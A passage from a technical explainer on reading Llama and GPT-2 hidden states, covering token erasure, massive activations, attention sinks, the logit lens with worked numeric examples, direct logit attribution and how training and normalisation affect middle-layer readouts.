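This seems odd, since whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. Either the early layers write vectors that partly cancel the token's embedding, or they write so much along overlapping directions that a linear probe can no longer pick the token out. The probe results alone don't distinguish these possibilities or prove that the information is gone. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 7B could still spell out a word's tokens from a single hidden state at layers 5 to 7. The hidden state probably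 still encodes the tokens as part of the word's identity, in a form that the linear probes didn't learn to decode.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the units that a model treats as words. They define the drop for one token as

δ = P(correct token at layer 1) − P(correct token at layer 9)

where the probes supply both probabilities. A sequence such as "Cal", "g", "ary" scores well if its pieces become harder to recover between these layers. The score falls if tokens outside the sequence become harder to recover too, so that "g", "ary" alone scores worse than all of "Calgary".

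Feucht and colleagues applied the score to 500 Wikipedia articles. It picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2 7B, 44.9% of them multi-token words or names. For Llama 3 8B it picked out about 900, and only 5% were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 has to assemble fewer ordinary words because its vocabulary is larger. This is plausible, but the score found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the Llama-2 text. Erasure is clear on average across many tokens, but it is an unreliable test for a particular phrase.

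Names and facts seem to work in a similar way. Feucht and colleagues cite 2022 patching work by Meng and colleagues, which found that the information a model retrieves about "The Space Needle" is concentrated at the last token of the name. A reading tool applied to "Space" could therefore work correctly and still show nothing about the landmark.

### From the current token to the next

At some depth, the hidden state has to shift from representing mainly the current token to representing a prediction. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift by comparing hidden states with the embeddings of the current and next tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, it came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar late shift, at a somewhat different depth. The shift did not happen at a single layer, and tokens in the same passage switched at different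 depths.

This measurement also depends on token embeddings. A middle-layer state that resembles neither token might hold a prediction in another form. The switch therefore marks when a prediction becomes readable through the vocabulary, which could be later than when the model forms it.

Lys and colleagues suspected that leftover traces of the current token get in the way of predicting the next one. They tested this in small GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters, in which they weakened the old stream before adding a layer's output:

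h(l+1) = α·h(l) + output of layer l

with α below 1. When they let a model learn where to do this, it came to weaken the stream almost entirely at the last layer, and its scores on four benchmarks rose by less than one point each. That fits their explanation, since the last layer is where traces of the old token would do most harm. But when they weakened the stream at one fixed layer, the first layer gave the most consistent improvement, and at the first layer there's hardly any prediction to interfere with. Some of the benefit probably comes from something else.

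### How much each layer changes the stream

In most transformers of this type, hidden states get longer with depth. Some of this growth comes from addition alone. If every block added a vector of length c at right angles to all the previous ones, the length after n blocks would be c√n, so going from 16 blocks to 64 would only double it. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports much faster growth in GPT-2 XL, about 4.5% per layer, which multiplies the length by about eight over 48 layers. Later blocks in that model must therefore add longer vectors than earlier ones.

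A late layer has to write more to the residual stream than an early layer to have the same effect on the prediction. Normalisation rescales only the copies of the stream that the blocks read, so a fixed-size addition changes the stream's direction less as the stream grows. An addition of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20 changes its direction by about 27 degrees, but the same addition to a stream of length 100 changes it by less than 6 degrees.

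In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues studied, including both sizes of Llama 3.2, the norm of the feed-forward blocks' outputs grows towards the final layers. The researchers take this as a sign that late layers contribute more. However, how much an output changes the direction of the hidden state depends on its norm relative to that of the residual stream it is added to.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this relative size in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. Layers in the second half of a model contributed much less than those in the first half, and the drop was fairly abrupt. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later computation. Lys and colleagues summarize the work as showing that early layers make large changes and later ones mostly refine the result.

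The two findings are compatible because a late feed-forward block can write a long vector that is still small relative to the stream. The relative figure is more useful for reading hidden states, since it indicates how much neighbouring layers should differ. Consecutive states in the second half of Llama 3.1 point in similar directions, so a readout that changes completely from one late layer to the next deserves some suspicion. However, a small change in direction can still change the top token if the top two logits are nearly tied.

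### Massive activations

At a few positions, the length of the hidden state depends very little on the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found coordinates in Llama-2 7B with values above 2,000, while a typical coordinate was around 0.2. These huge values occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token of the input and at the first full stop or line break. The second layer writes them, and layer 31 cancels them.

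When the researchers set only these few values to zero, the model became useless at predicting text, but setting them to their average over many inputs left its performance practically unchanged. So the model needs these values, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text. They work more like constants that training has stored in the residual stream.

Later tokens attend heavily to the same positions, and RMSNorm helps explain how. If one of a vector's 4,096 coordinates is 2,000, the vector's root mean square is at least 2,000/64, or about 31. After RMSNorm divides by that number, an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.006. The rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the first token is. Each attention head computes a nearly constant key from it and can learn queries that match that key.

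A head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In that case, the head can put most of its weight on the first token, which every later position can attend to, and add nearly the same vector each time. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore weak evidence that the model is using that token's meaning.

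Massive activations can also distort measurements of the residual stream. Suppose 99 hidden states have length 20 and the one at the first token has length 2,000, so the average is about 40. A researcher who plots average length by depth without removing the first token would see a jump at layer 2 and a fall near the end, even if nothing changed at the other 99 positions. A reading tool applied to the first token in the middle layers mostly processes a constant, so the words it produces are unlikely to describe the text.

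These enormous values also complicate the layer-deletion test. Deleting the second layer of Llama-2 7B would remove the feed-forward block that writes them, and setting them to zero is enough to wreck the model. Severe damage from that deletion would therefore not show that the layer joins tokens into words. The attention and word-recognition experiments on Llama-2 are better evidence that it does.

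### How far the stage picture holds

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. Several kinds of work can happen in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. In the abstract of the paper's conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the four stages a hypothesis, where the preprint had called them a framework.

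Researchers disagree about whether layers have separate jobs. On an older view, called iterative inference, every layer moves the same prediction a little closer to its final form. This fits well with the fact that models survive having middle layers swapped, since a swap would break a model whose layers did distinct jobs in a fixed order. Lad and colleagues found evidence for stages when they compared layers by whether they treat the same inputs as similar. Blocks of neighbouring layers resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Both views could be partly right, with gradual refinement inside a block and a change of work between blocks. The measurements of Llama 3.1 by Csordás and colleagues support one clear division, near the middle, and don't by themselves require four stages.

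The details also vary between models. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which lower particular logits. Both shares are several times higher than in GPT-2 or Pythia. Llama's attention block can already draw on earlier tokens in the first layer, so that layer does more than extend the input embedding, which is how Lad and colleagues describe it.

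Csordás and colleagues tested models on problems with varying numbers of steps and found no evidence that they used deeper layers to combine more intermediate results. They also fitted linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar work over more layers. If that holds across Llama sizes, researchers have good reason to compare layers at the same relative depth, but the extra layers don't necessarily give the larger model extra steps of reasoning.

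Researchers have also reported three phases in Llama-2's translations and, using the Jacobian lens, distinct bands of layers. Both results come from vocabulary readouts, so their resemblance to the four stages only weakly supports those stages. The early-layer results give a firmer test. In Llama-2 7B, when a word is split into several tokens, a good reading tool should detect the word at its last token by about the middle of the model. It shouldn't detect the word one token earlier unless the beginning of the word is enough to identify it.

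## How the logit lens decodes a middle layer

The logit lens is the simplest vocabulary readout and needs no training. It treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to decode the hidden state at "is" as it enters layer 20 of Llama-2 7B. She runs the prompt once, saves h(20) and applies the model's final RMSNorm to it. Then she multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix and sorts the tokens by logit, or applies softmax if she also wants probabilities. For token t at layer l,

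lens(t, l) = u(t) · RMSNorm(h(l))

A single run produces a hidden state for every layer and every position, so researchers usually print the results as a grid. Each cell shows the top token, and the cell's colour shows a number such as that token's probability.

Some versions leave out part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues, for example, write the lens as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state, with no RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides all the coordinates by the same positive number, and leaving out that step changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. It also multiplies the coordinates by gains that differ between them, and leaving those out can change the order as well.

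Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the full forward pass. In a model with L layers,

h(final) = h(l) + [a(l) + f(l)] + [a(l+1) + f(l+1)] + … + [a(L) + f(L)]

The model computes its real logits by applying RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix to this whole sum. Setting every bracket to zero leaves only h(l), and applying the same two steps to it gives the logit lens. Its output is what the model would predict if layer l and all later layers added nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts reading tools for non-experts, describes this as what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer.

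In a real run, the later layers add to the hidden state, so a token that leads at layer 10 may be far down the list by layer 30. Belrose and colleagues also point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for the later layers' outputs, since a layer's average output may be far from zero. The top tokens are informative only if the middle layers store information along roughly the same directions that the output step reads.

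### A worked example

Suppose a model has a hidden state with four coordinates and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding rows are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "France" and (0, 0, 2, 0) for "the", and all the gains are 1. Halfway through the model, the hidden state is (1, 3, 1, 0).

The squares of the coordinates add up to 11, so the root mean square is √(11/4), or 1.658. Dividing the state by it gives (0.603, 1.809, 0.603, 0). Each token's logit is twice the matching coordinate. The later layers then add (5, −1, 0, 0) to the original state, which makes the final state (6, 2, 1, 0). Its root mean square is √(41/4), or 3.202, and the rescaled vector is (1.874, 0.625, 0.312, 0).

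| Token | Middle logit | e to that power | Middle probability | Final logit | e to that power | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.206 | 3.34 | 7.6% | 3.748 | 42.4 | 88.8% |
| France | 3.618 | 37.3 | 84.8% | 1.249 | 3.49 | 7.3% |
| the | 1.206 | 3.34 | 7.6% | 0.625 | 1.87 | 3.9% |

In the middle of the model, the lens gives "France" a probability of about 85%. The model may be predicting "France" as the next word, or it may be storing the country so that a later layer can look up its capital, and the lens scores both cases the same way.

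The later layers removed only a third of the "France" coordinate, although the probability of "France" fell from 85% to 7%. If they had added (5, 0, 0, 0) and left that coordinate alone, "France" would still have dropped to about 14%, because "Paris" grew and the probabilities have to add up to one. A falling probability in the lens is therefore weak evidence that a layer removed anything.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

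The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, an August 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so the vectors at both ends of the model correspond to words. To test whether the vectors in between do too, nostalgebraist decoded the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, normalising the hidden states but leaving out the learned gains.

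The very early layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, which later layers refined. After "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers favoured "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma (the next word in the abstract is "billion"). The final prediction was often among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even when it wasn't yet first.

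The lens almost never showed the current token, which surprised nostalgebraist. The input seemed to vanish after the first layer rather than gradually turn into the output. According to an addition to the post, however, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is well above chance.

Another example shows how much the lens can miss. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". The word ranked first in the lens's output only in the last layers, although the model must have kept some record of it earlier to copy it. According to the post, the lens extracts only some of the information in the hidden states.

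In July 2023, Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 7B in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*. Her main example was the hidden state at the end of "The capital of Germany is". She numbered the layers from 0 to 31.

| Layer | What the lens showed |
|---|---|
| 0 | "nt", probably because "isn't" is common |
| 11 | "Metropol" and "град", which Rimsky reads as words for "city" |
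| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | "Capital" and "Germany" starting to combine into "Berlin" |
| 20–24 | "Berlin" rising from under 1% to 96% |
| 24–31 | "Berlin" losing some ground to continuations such as "the" and "home" |

The model's final output gave "Berlin" a lower probability than the lens did at layer 24. This makes sense, since the sentence could also reasonably begin "The capital of Germany is home to".

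Rimsky also decoded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately, before and after the model added them to the residual stream. The attention output of layer 24 often produced words related to countries, even when the prompt wasn't about one. For "My favorite dish to eat is", it produced words for Asian and Italian food, and for "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it produced Hawaii, which the model never mentioned in its continuation. She calls layer 24 the country layer, though she bases this on only a handful of prompts.

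She also tried an intervention on the Germany prompt, mixing in attention outputs from a run on the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette", scaled by 0.7. When she did this at layer 13, the model called the capital "the most popular city in the world". At layer 14, where the lens had first shown relevant English words, it answered "the city of Paris". The lens had helped identify a useful layer here, but a single prompt can't show how often it would.

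### Reading one component at a time

Rimsky normalised each block's output on its own before decoding it. This gives a list of words but hides how strongly the block affects the prediction. In the four-coordinate example, the update (5, −1, 0, 0) decodes to "Paris" at about 97%. An update a hundred times smaller, (0.05, −0.01, 0, 0), gives the same result because RMSNorm removes the difference in length. Yet adding the small update to (1, 3, 1, 0) would leave "France" as the top word at 84%.

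*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions Mary and John and ends where the next word should be "Mary". Decoding the attention output of layer 10 on its own ranks "John" first and gives "Mary" a probability of only about 2%. But once the model adds this output to the residual stream, the lens gives "Mary" almost 93%. The attention block's top word alone would therefore have been misleading about the prediction after that block.

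Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by dividing every component by the root mean square of the complete final state. To compare "Paris" with "France", first subtract one unembedding row from the other and multiply by the gains:

w = g · (u(Paris) − u(France)), coordinate by coordinate

z(Paris) − z(France) = [w · e + Σ w · a(l) + Σ w · f(l)] / RMS(h(final))

Here e is the input embedding, and the sums run over all layers. In the example, w is (2, −2, 0, 0). The middle state contributes (2 − 6)/3.202, or −1.25, and the later update contributes (10 + 2)/3.202, or +3.75. Together they give 2.50, which matches the difference between the final logits in the table.

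The split is mathematically exact, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows for models that use RMSNorm, but computing the sum can introduce small errors. In one case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions added up to 0.04 more than the true difference of 4.31 logits.

Because each head averages over token positions, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) can also divide a head's contribution by source token, to show how much of its push towards "Paris" came from the position of "France" and how much from "capital". When Katz and Belinkov ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts, they found that a head's averaged values have to go through the attention block's last matrix before the projection. Without that step, the top 50 tokens showed no relation to those of the block's output.

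These sums can show whether a few or many components are responsible for an answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies them to models that learn labels from examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct effect on the choice between two labels, but it took 46 to reach 80%. In SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, it took 8 heads to reach half and 45 to reach 80%.

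Direct logit attribution credits only the last component that wrote the answer. Suppose a block in layer 5 writes "France" into the residual stream, and a head in layer 20 uses it to write "Paris". The block may get no credit, even though the model would fail without it.

### Reading neurons as tokens

The same projection works on individual neurons, the inner units of a feed-forward block. The last matrix of the block holds one fixed vector for each neuron, and the block's output is a weighted sum of these vectors:

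f = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The weights m depend on the text, but the vectors v are fixed after training, so a researcher can compute the dot products u(t) · vᵢ without running any text through the model. These dot products show which tokens neuron i favours. If we ignore RMSNorm, adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the odds between two tokens by e to the power of mᵢ times the difference in their dot products. With a weight of 2 and a difference of 0.5, the odds go up by a factor of about 2.7.

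In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested how readable these vectors are in the smallest GPT-2 and in WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns that covered at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. For example, one GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

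In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In WikiLM, it was 55% against 23%. The random vectors serve as a baseline because people find patterns in random lists too. The outputs of whole feed-forward blocks were harder to read than single neurons. Only about 12% of their top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, excluding patterns made of punctuation and common function words.

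Llama 3.2 1B has both readable and unreadable neurons. These are four of the first twenty neurons in layer 13 of the instruction-tuned version, counting layers and neurons from 0:

| Neuron | Tokens with the largest dot products | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | coming, Coming, Up | 0.312 |
| 14 | det, Det, DET | 0.225 |
| 13 | disconnected, connection, connect | 0.087 |
| 0 | hazi, unders, Lak, OK, igrants | 0.080 |

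Neuron 6 is clearly related to "coming up". Neuron 0 is about equally close to several unrelated tokens, so its token list is probably little help in identifying its function. Strongly aligned neurons are more common in the later layers of this model, which fits the earlier evidence that late layers are involved in prediction.

The table gives absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a vector points towards its tokens or away from them. Even the sign of the dot product wouldn't be enough to tell what the neuron does on a particular text. Llama's feed-forward block multiplies the output of a gate by a second number that can be negative, so the weight m can be negative too. The same neuron can therefore raise the logit of "coming" in one sentence and lower it in another.

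### Answers that appear early and disappear late

Some recent studies use the lens to find out why a model gives a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better.

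The evidence that the models represent the count comes from trained probes. At the last token of the word, linear probes trained on other words recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. They could do this even when the model went on to answer wrongly. Datta and colleagues show that, for Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, and stayed below 80%.

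Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model. At each layer, they measured the probability of the answer the model finally gave, minus the probability of the correct one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points, while the last attention block added 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect was more spread out. The second-to-last feed-forward block added about 4 points, the last attention block about 9, and the last feed-forward block about 8. They conclude that late layers suppress the correct count.

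The gap is a weak measure of suppression. Suppose the lens gives the wrong number 10% and the right one 8%, and the last layer makes both five times as likely. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, with the wrong number at 50% and the right one at 40%, even though the layer raised both by the same factor. The final gap must also be positive because the sample contains only wrong answers. The probes are good evidence that the count is decodable, but a 7.5-point change isn't enough to show that Llama's last block actively suppresses it.

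*In-Context Fixation* (2026) has a stronger design because it compares the lens's output under two conditions. It gave Llama-3.2-1B classification tasks with labeled examples in the prompt. In one condition, the labels led the model away from the correct answer, and the other condition was a control. At layers 9 to 11, the lens ranked the correct answer first almost 100% of the time in both conditions. By layer 14, the rate had fallen to 0% with the misleading labels and to 49% in the control.

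Any fixed bias in the lens should affect both conditions alike, so the difference at layer 14 probably comes from the labels. But accuracy in the control also fell by half, and the labels can't explain that drop. The study also used patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. Replacing activations in five layers together closed 89.2% of the difference between the conditions. Layer 14 had the largest effect of any single layer, at only 6.7%, so the override doesn't seem to happen in a single layer.

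### The layer at which a choice settles

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the lens to look for the layer where a model picks its answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on 100 questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they ranked the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" by logit. They define the decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most.

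For Llama, this was layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and layer 23 on the fourth:

| Dataset | Decision layer | Lens accuracy before it | Lens accuracy at and after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| QASC | 18 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18 | 25% | 45% | 59% |
| SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% |

The definition always gives a decision layer, even if the ranking improves gradually, so the evidence is the size of the jump. In Qwen, lens accuracy on CommonsenseQA jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25 of 36, and the final accuracy was 86%. Qwen's eventual answer nearly always ranked first from that layer on.

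The evidence for a firm commitment is weaker in Llama. At layer 18 its eventual answer had an average rank of 1.42 on QASC, so it was often still in second place or lower, and final accuracy was 15 points higher than accuracy at that layer. The paper suggests that one could remove the layers after the decision point, up to 43.75% of the model for Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. That looks plausible for Qwen on these questions, but it would probably lower Llama's accuracy considerably. Fine-tuning the model also moved the decision point from layer 23 to 18 on SuperGPQA.

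Llama may already have an answer before layer 18, even though accuracy there is near 25%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that earlier layers may score another form of the same choice higher, such as "b" or "second", which their ranking leaves out. The model could also have worked out the answer's content without connecting it to a letter.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction to the logit lens. The study covered GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The valid options rose to the top in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later.

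Gupta and colleagues also checked this with a patching experiment that uses no lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a question with options A to D, they replaced its hidden state with one from a task where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a later layer. They report similar results for their other models. So by the later layers the hidden state carries a choice among particular answers, and this began close to the layer their lens had indicated.

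## What must be true for the vocabulary readout to work

The logit lens prints a list of tokens for any hidden state, even one that holds nothing the output step can read. The list is informative only if the middle layers store information along directions that the output step reads, and those directions noticeably change the token scores. The final RMSNorm must also suit a state from the middle of the model, the researcher must choose the right vocabulary matrix for the layer, and the vocabulary must contain a token that names the information. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

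### Shared coordinates

Equal width lets a researcher apply the unembedding matrix at any layer, but it doesn't give a coordinate the same meaning at every depth.

In the earlier four-coordinate example, the output step read "Paris" from the first coordinate, "France" from the second and "the" from the third. The middle state was (1, 3, 1, 0), and the lens gave "France" about 85%. Suppose the middle layers instead store the country in the fourth coordinate, so that the state is (1, 0, 1, 3), and a later block moves it to the second coordinate. The middle state represents the country as strongly as before, but the lens now gives "France" only 13% and gives "Paris" and "the" 43.5% each.

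Whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless later blocks cancel it, which is the main reason to expect shared coordinates. But this doesn't make a middle block write along the unembedding rows. A block that has computed a likely next token can improve the prediction by writing along that token's row. Writing an intermediate result this way is less useful, because adding the row for "France" makes the model more likely to output "France", and a later block may have to undo this.

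One test of the readout is how well it predicts the actual next token from a middle layer. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) ran this test on four models in *LayerSkip*, a Meta project to make Llama models faster. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the readout assigns to the actual next token. A readout that assigns every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama 2 and 128,256 for Llama 3.

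| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, last layer | Wikipedia perplexity, middle layer | MMLU, last layer | MMLU, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.32 | 1,900 | 46.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 3.97 | 507 | 55.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 | 110,000 | 66.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.52 | 218,000 | 31.2% | 25.8% |

At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the lens is barely better than giving every token the same probability, and at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B it is worse. The lens does much better on the Llama 2 models, but it is still more than a hundred times worse at their middle layers than at their last ones.

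Perplexity is a harsh test of a readout meant only for reading words. It counts "France" as a mistake when the next word is "Paris", even if the model is processing France at that point, and it heavily penalises confident errors. The multiple-choice exam MMLU tests only how the readout ranks the four answer letters. Reading from the middle layer lowers Llama-2 13B's score by just six points, but Llama 3 8B falls almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The middle layer may be too early for Llama 3 8B, since the answer letter emerged only around layer 18 in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

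Elhoushi and colleagues also followed the top token through all 32 layers of the first LLaMA 7B while it completed a Python function. On average, the model needed 23.45 layers to reach its final choice. The lens showed "range" as early as layer 7, lost it between layers 22 and 26, and then showed it again. The word "for" at the start of a simple loop appeared only at the last layer. This is one prompt, but it shows that a correct early readout can change in later layers.

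### Training that changes what the lens can read

Ordinary training rewards a model only for its last-layer prediction, so nothing directly pushes the middle layers to work with the output step. Elhoushi and colleagues changed this by applying the same final RMSNorm and unembedding matrix after earlier layers too, and training on all of those predictions together:

loss = w₁·loss(layer 1) + w₂·loss(layer 2) + … + w(L)·loss(layer L)

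Each term in the training loss measures how badly the lens predicts the next token from one layer. The weights add up to one and are larger for later layers, where prediction is easier. To save computation, the researchers used only some of the layers in each training step. They also skipped layers at random, later ones more often, so that the model would rely less on the later layers.

After further training of this kind, the middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.12 in Llama-2 7B and from 110,000 to 12.2 in Llama 3 8B. The width and number of layers didn't change, so whether the lens works depends on how the model was trained and not only on its architecture. But the training lowered Llama 3 8B's final MMLU score from 66.5% to 60.5%, even though the model had seen another 419 billion tokens. It also changed the hidden states, so a clear readout from the retrained model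 doesn't show that the original Llama held the same information in a form the lens couldn't read.

Ordinary training can make the middle layers harder to read. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer Llama-style model with 1.5 billion parameters three times, on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more training, the last layer got better at predicting code, but the perplexity at layer 12 rose sharply. Applying the training loss to earlier layers as well prevented the rise, and random layer skipping reduced it. The researchers suggest that this explains why Llama 3 is so much harder to read halfway through than Llama 2, since Meta trained it on several times as much text. Llama 3's larger vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because it raises the perplexity of a uniform guess only fourfold, while the middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia is 58 times higher in Llama 3 8B than in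 Llama-2 7B.

A model can have understandable parts and still be hard to read with the logit lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters that were not based on Llama. Each feed-forward unit in these models combines two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B. Some units compute A·B, which is high only when both numbers are high, and others compute A·(1 − B), which is high only when A is high and B is low. Extra training penalties push the numbers towards 0 or 1 while ensuring that they still vary with the text. In the most successful model, 78% of the numbers became clear detectors of something in the input.

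The logit lens still produced noise in the middle of this model. Its decoding accuracy there was about 5–8%, compared with 30–36% with a trained linear map for each layer. For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the plain lens showed signs of the answer "worst" only in the last three layers, while the trained version showed them about six layers earlier. The noise probably remains because Oskin's method constrains what a unit responds to but not what it writes. LayerSkip trains the readout itself, so it affects the lens much more directly. Oskin's results come from a single training run per model, and the models are far smaller than most Llamas.

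### Normalisation

The model learned the gains in its final RMSNorm for states from the last layer. The middle blocks read the residual stream through their own RMSNorms, each with its own gains, so a coordinate with a large effect in layer 20 can have a small gain in the final RMSNorm.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) merges Llama 2's gains into the next matrix. The lens's direction for a token is then its unembedding row with each coordinate multiplied by the final gain for that coordinate. Changing the gains can therefore change the top token. For the example middle state (1, 3, 1, 0), "France" had a logit of 3.62 and "Paris" 1.21. If the gain on the first coordinate were 4 instead of 1, "Paris" would have a logit of 4.82 and come first. To check how much a readout depends on the gains, a researcher can set them all to one and see whether the top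 tokens change. The first logit-lens grids for GPT-2 left out the gains and still showed sensible words.

Because the hidden state is divided by its root mean square, adding length in a direction that no token uses changes the readout's confidence. Multiplying the whole state by a positive number has no effect. Suppose the middle state is (1, 3, 1, 10) instead of (1, 3, 1, 0). All three unembedding rows have a zero in the fourth coordinate, so the added 10 can't favour any word. But the squares now add up to 111, and the root mean square rises from 1.66 to 5.27.

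| Token | Logit for (1, 3, 1, 0) | Probability | Logit for (1, 3, 1, 10) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.206 | 7.6% | 0.380 | 24.2% |
| France | 3.618 | 84.8% | 1.139 | 51.7% |
| the | 1.206 | 7.6% | 0.380 | 24.2% |

"France" is still first, but its probability has dropped from about 85% to about 52%. If the fourth coordinate were 100, it would drop to 35%, barely more than the 33% of an even three-way split.

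Comparing lens probabilities between layers is therefore risky. If a later block adds (0, 0, 0, −10) to the second state, the probability of "France" rises from 52% back to 85%. A plot by layer would suggest that this block had strengthened the prediction, although it added nothing in the "France" direction. The massive activations in Llama-2 7B have the same effect on a larger scale at the few token positions where they occur.

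The division leaves the order of the tokens alone, and a researcher can undo it by multiplying the difference between two logits by the root mean square:

[z(France) − z(Paris)] · RMS(h) = 4

This holds for both states because the part that separates the two words is the same in each. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations to focus on how the layers' outputs add up, and say that interpretability studies often do the same. Leaving it out is fine for explaining the sum, but not for interpreting a probability from the middle of the model.

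The LayerSkip perplexities don't show whether the coordinates or the confidence is wrong. The MMLU scores depend only on how the answer letters are ranked, so the division can't have caused the steep drop in Llama 3 8B.

### Tied and untied vocabularies

In a model with tied embeddings, the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix are the same table. An untied model learns two separate tables.

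Some Llama models tie the two tables and others keep them separate. The first LLaMA 7B has separate tables, according to Elhoushi and colleagues, and so do the Llama 2 models that Cancedda studied, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list Llama 3 as untied too. For the two small text models of Llama 3.2, the functions that build them in PyTorch's model library, *llama3_2_1b* and *llama3_2_3b*, tie the tables by default, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also names Llama 3.2 as a tied family. Tying saves a lot of space in a small model. One table for Llama 3.2 1B has about 263 million numbers, so a second would make the model about a fifth larger. Researchers who compare Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B are therefore comparing models that differ in tying as well as size.

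In *Patterns and Messages*, a blog post about GPT-2, McCormick says he isn't sure that comparing internal vectors with word vectors could work in untied models such as Llama 3, which have separate sets of word vectors for input and output. GPT-2 is tied, meaning it uses one set for both, so he could compare any internal vector with that set. He studied only the smallest GPT-2.

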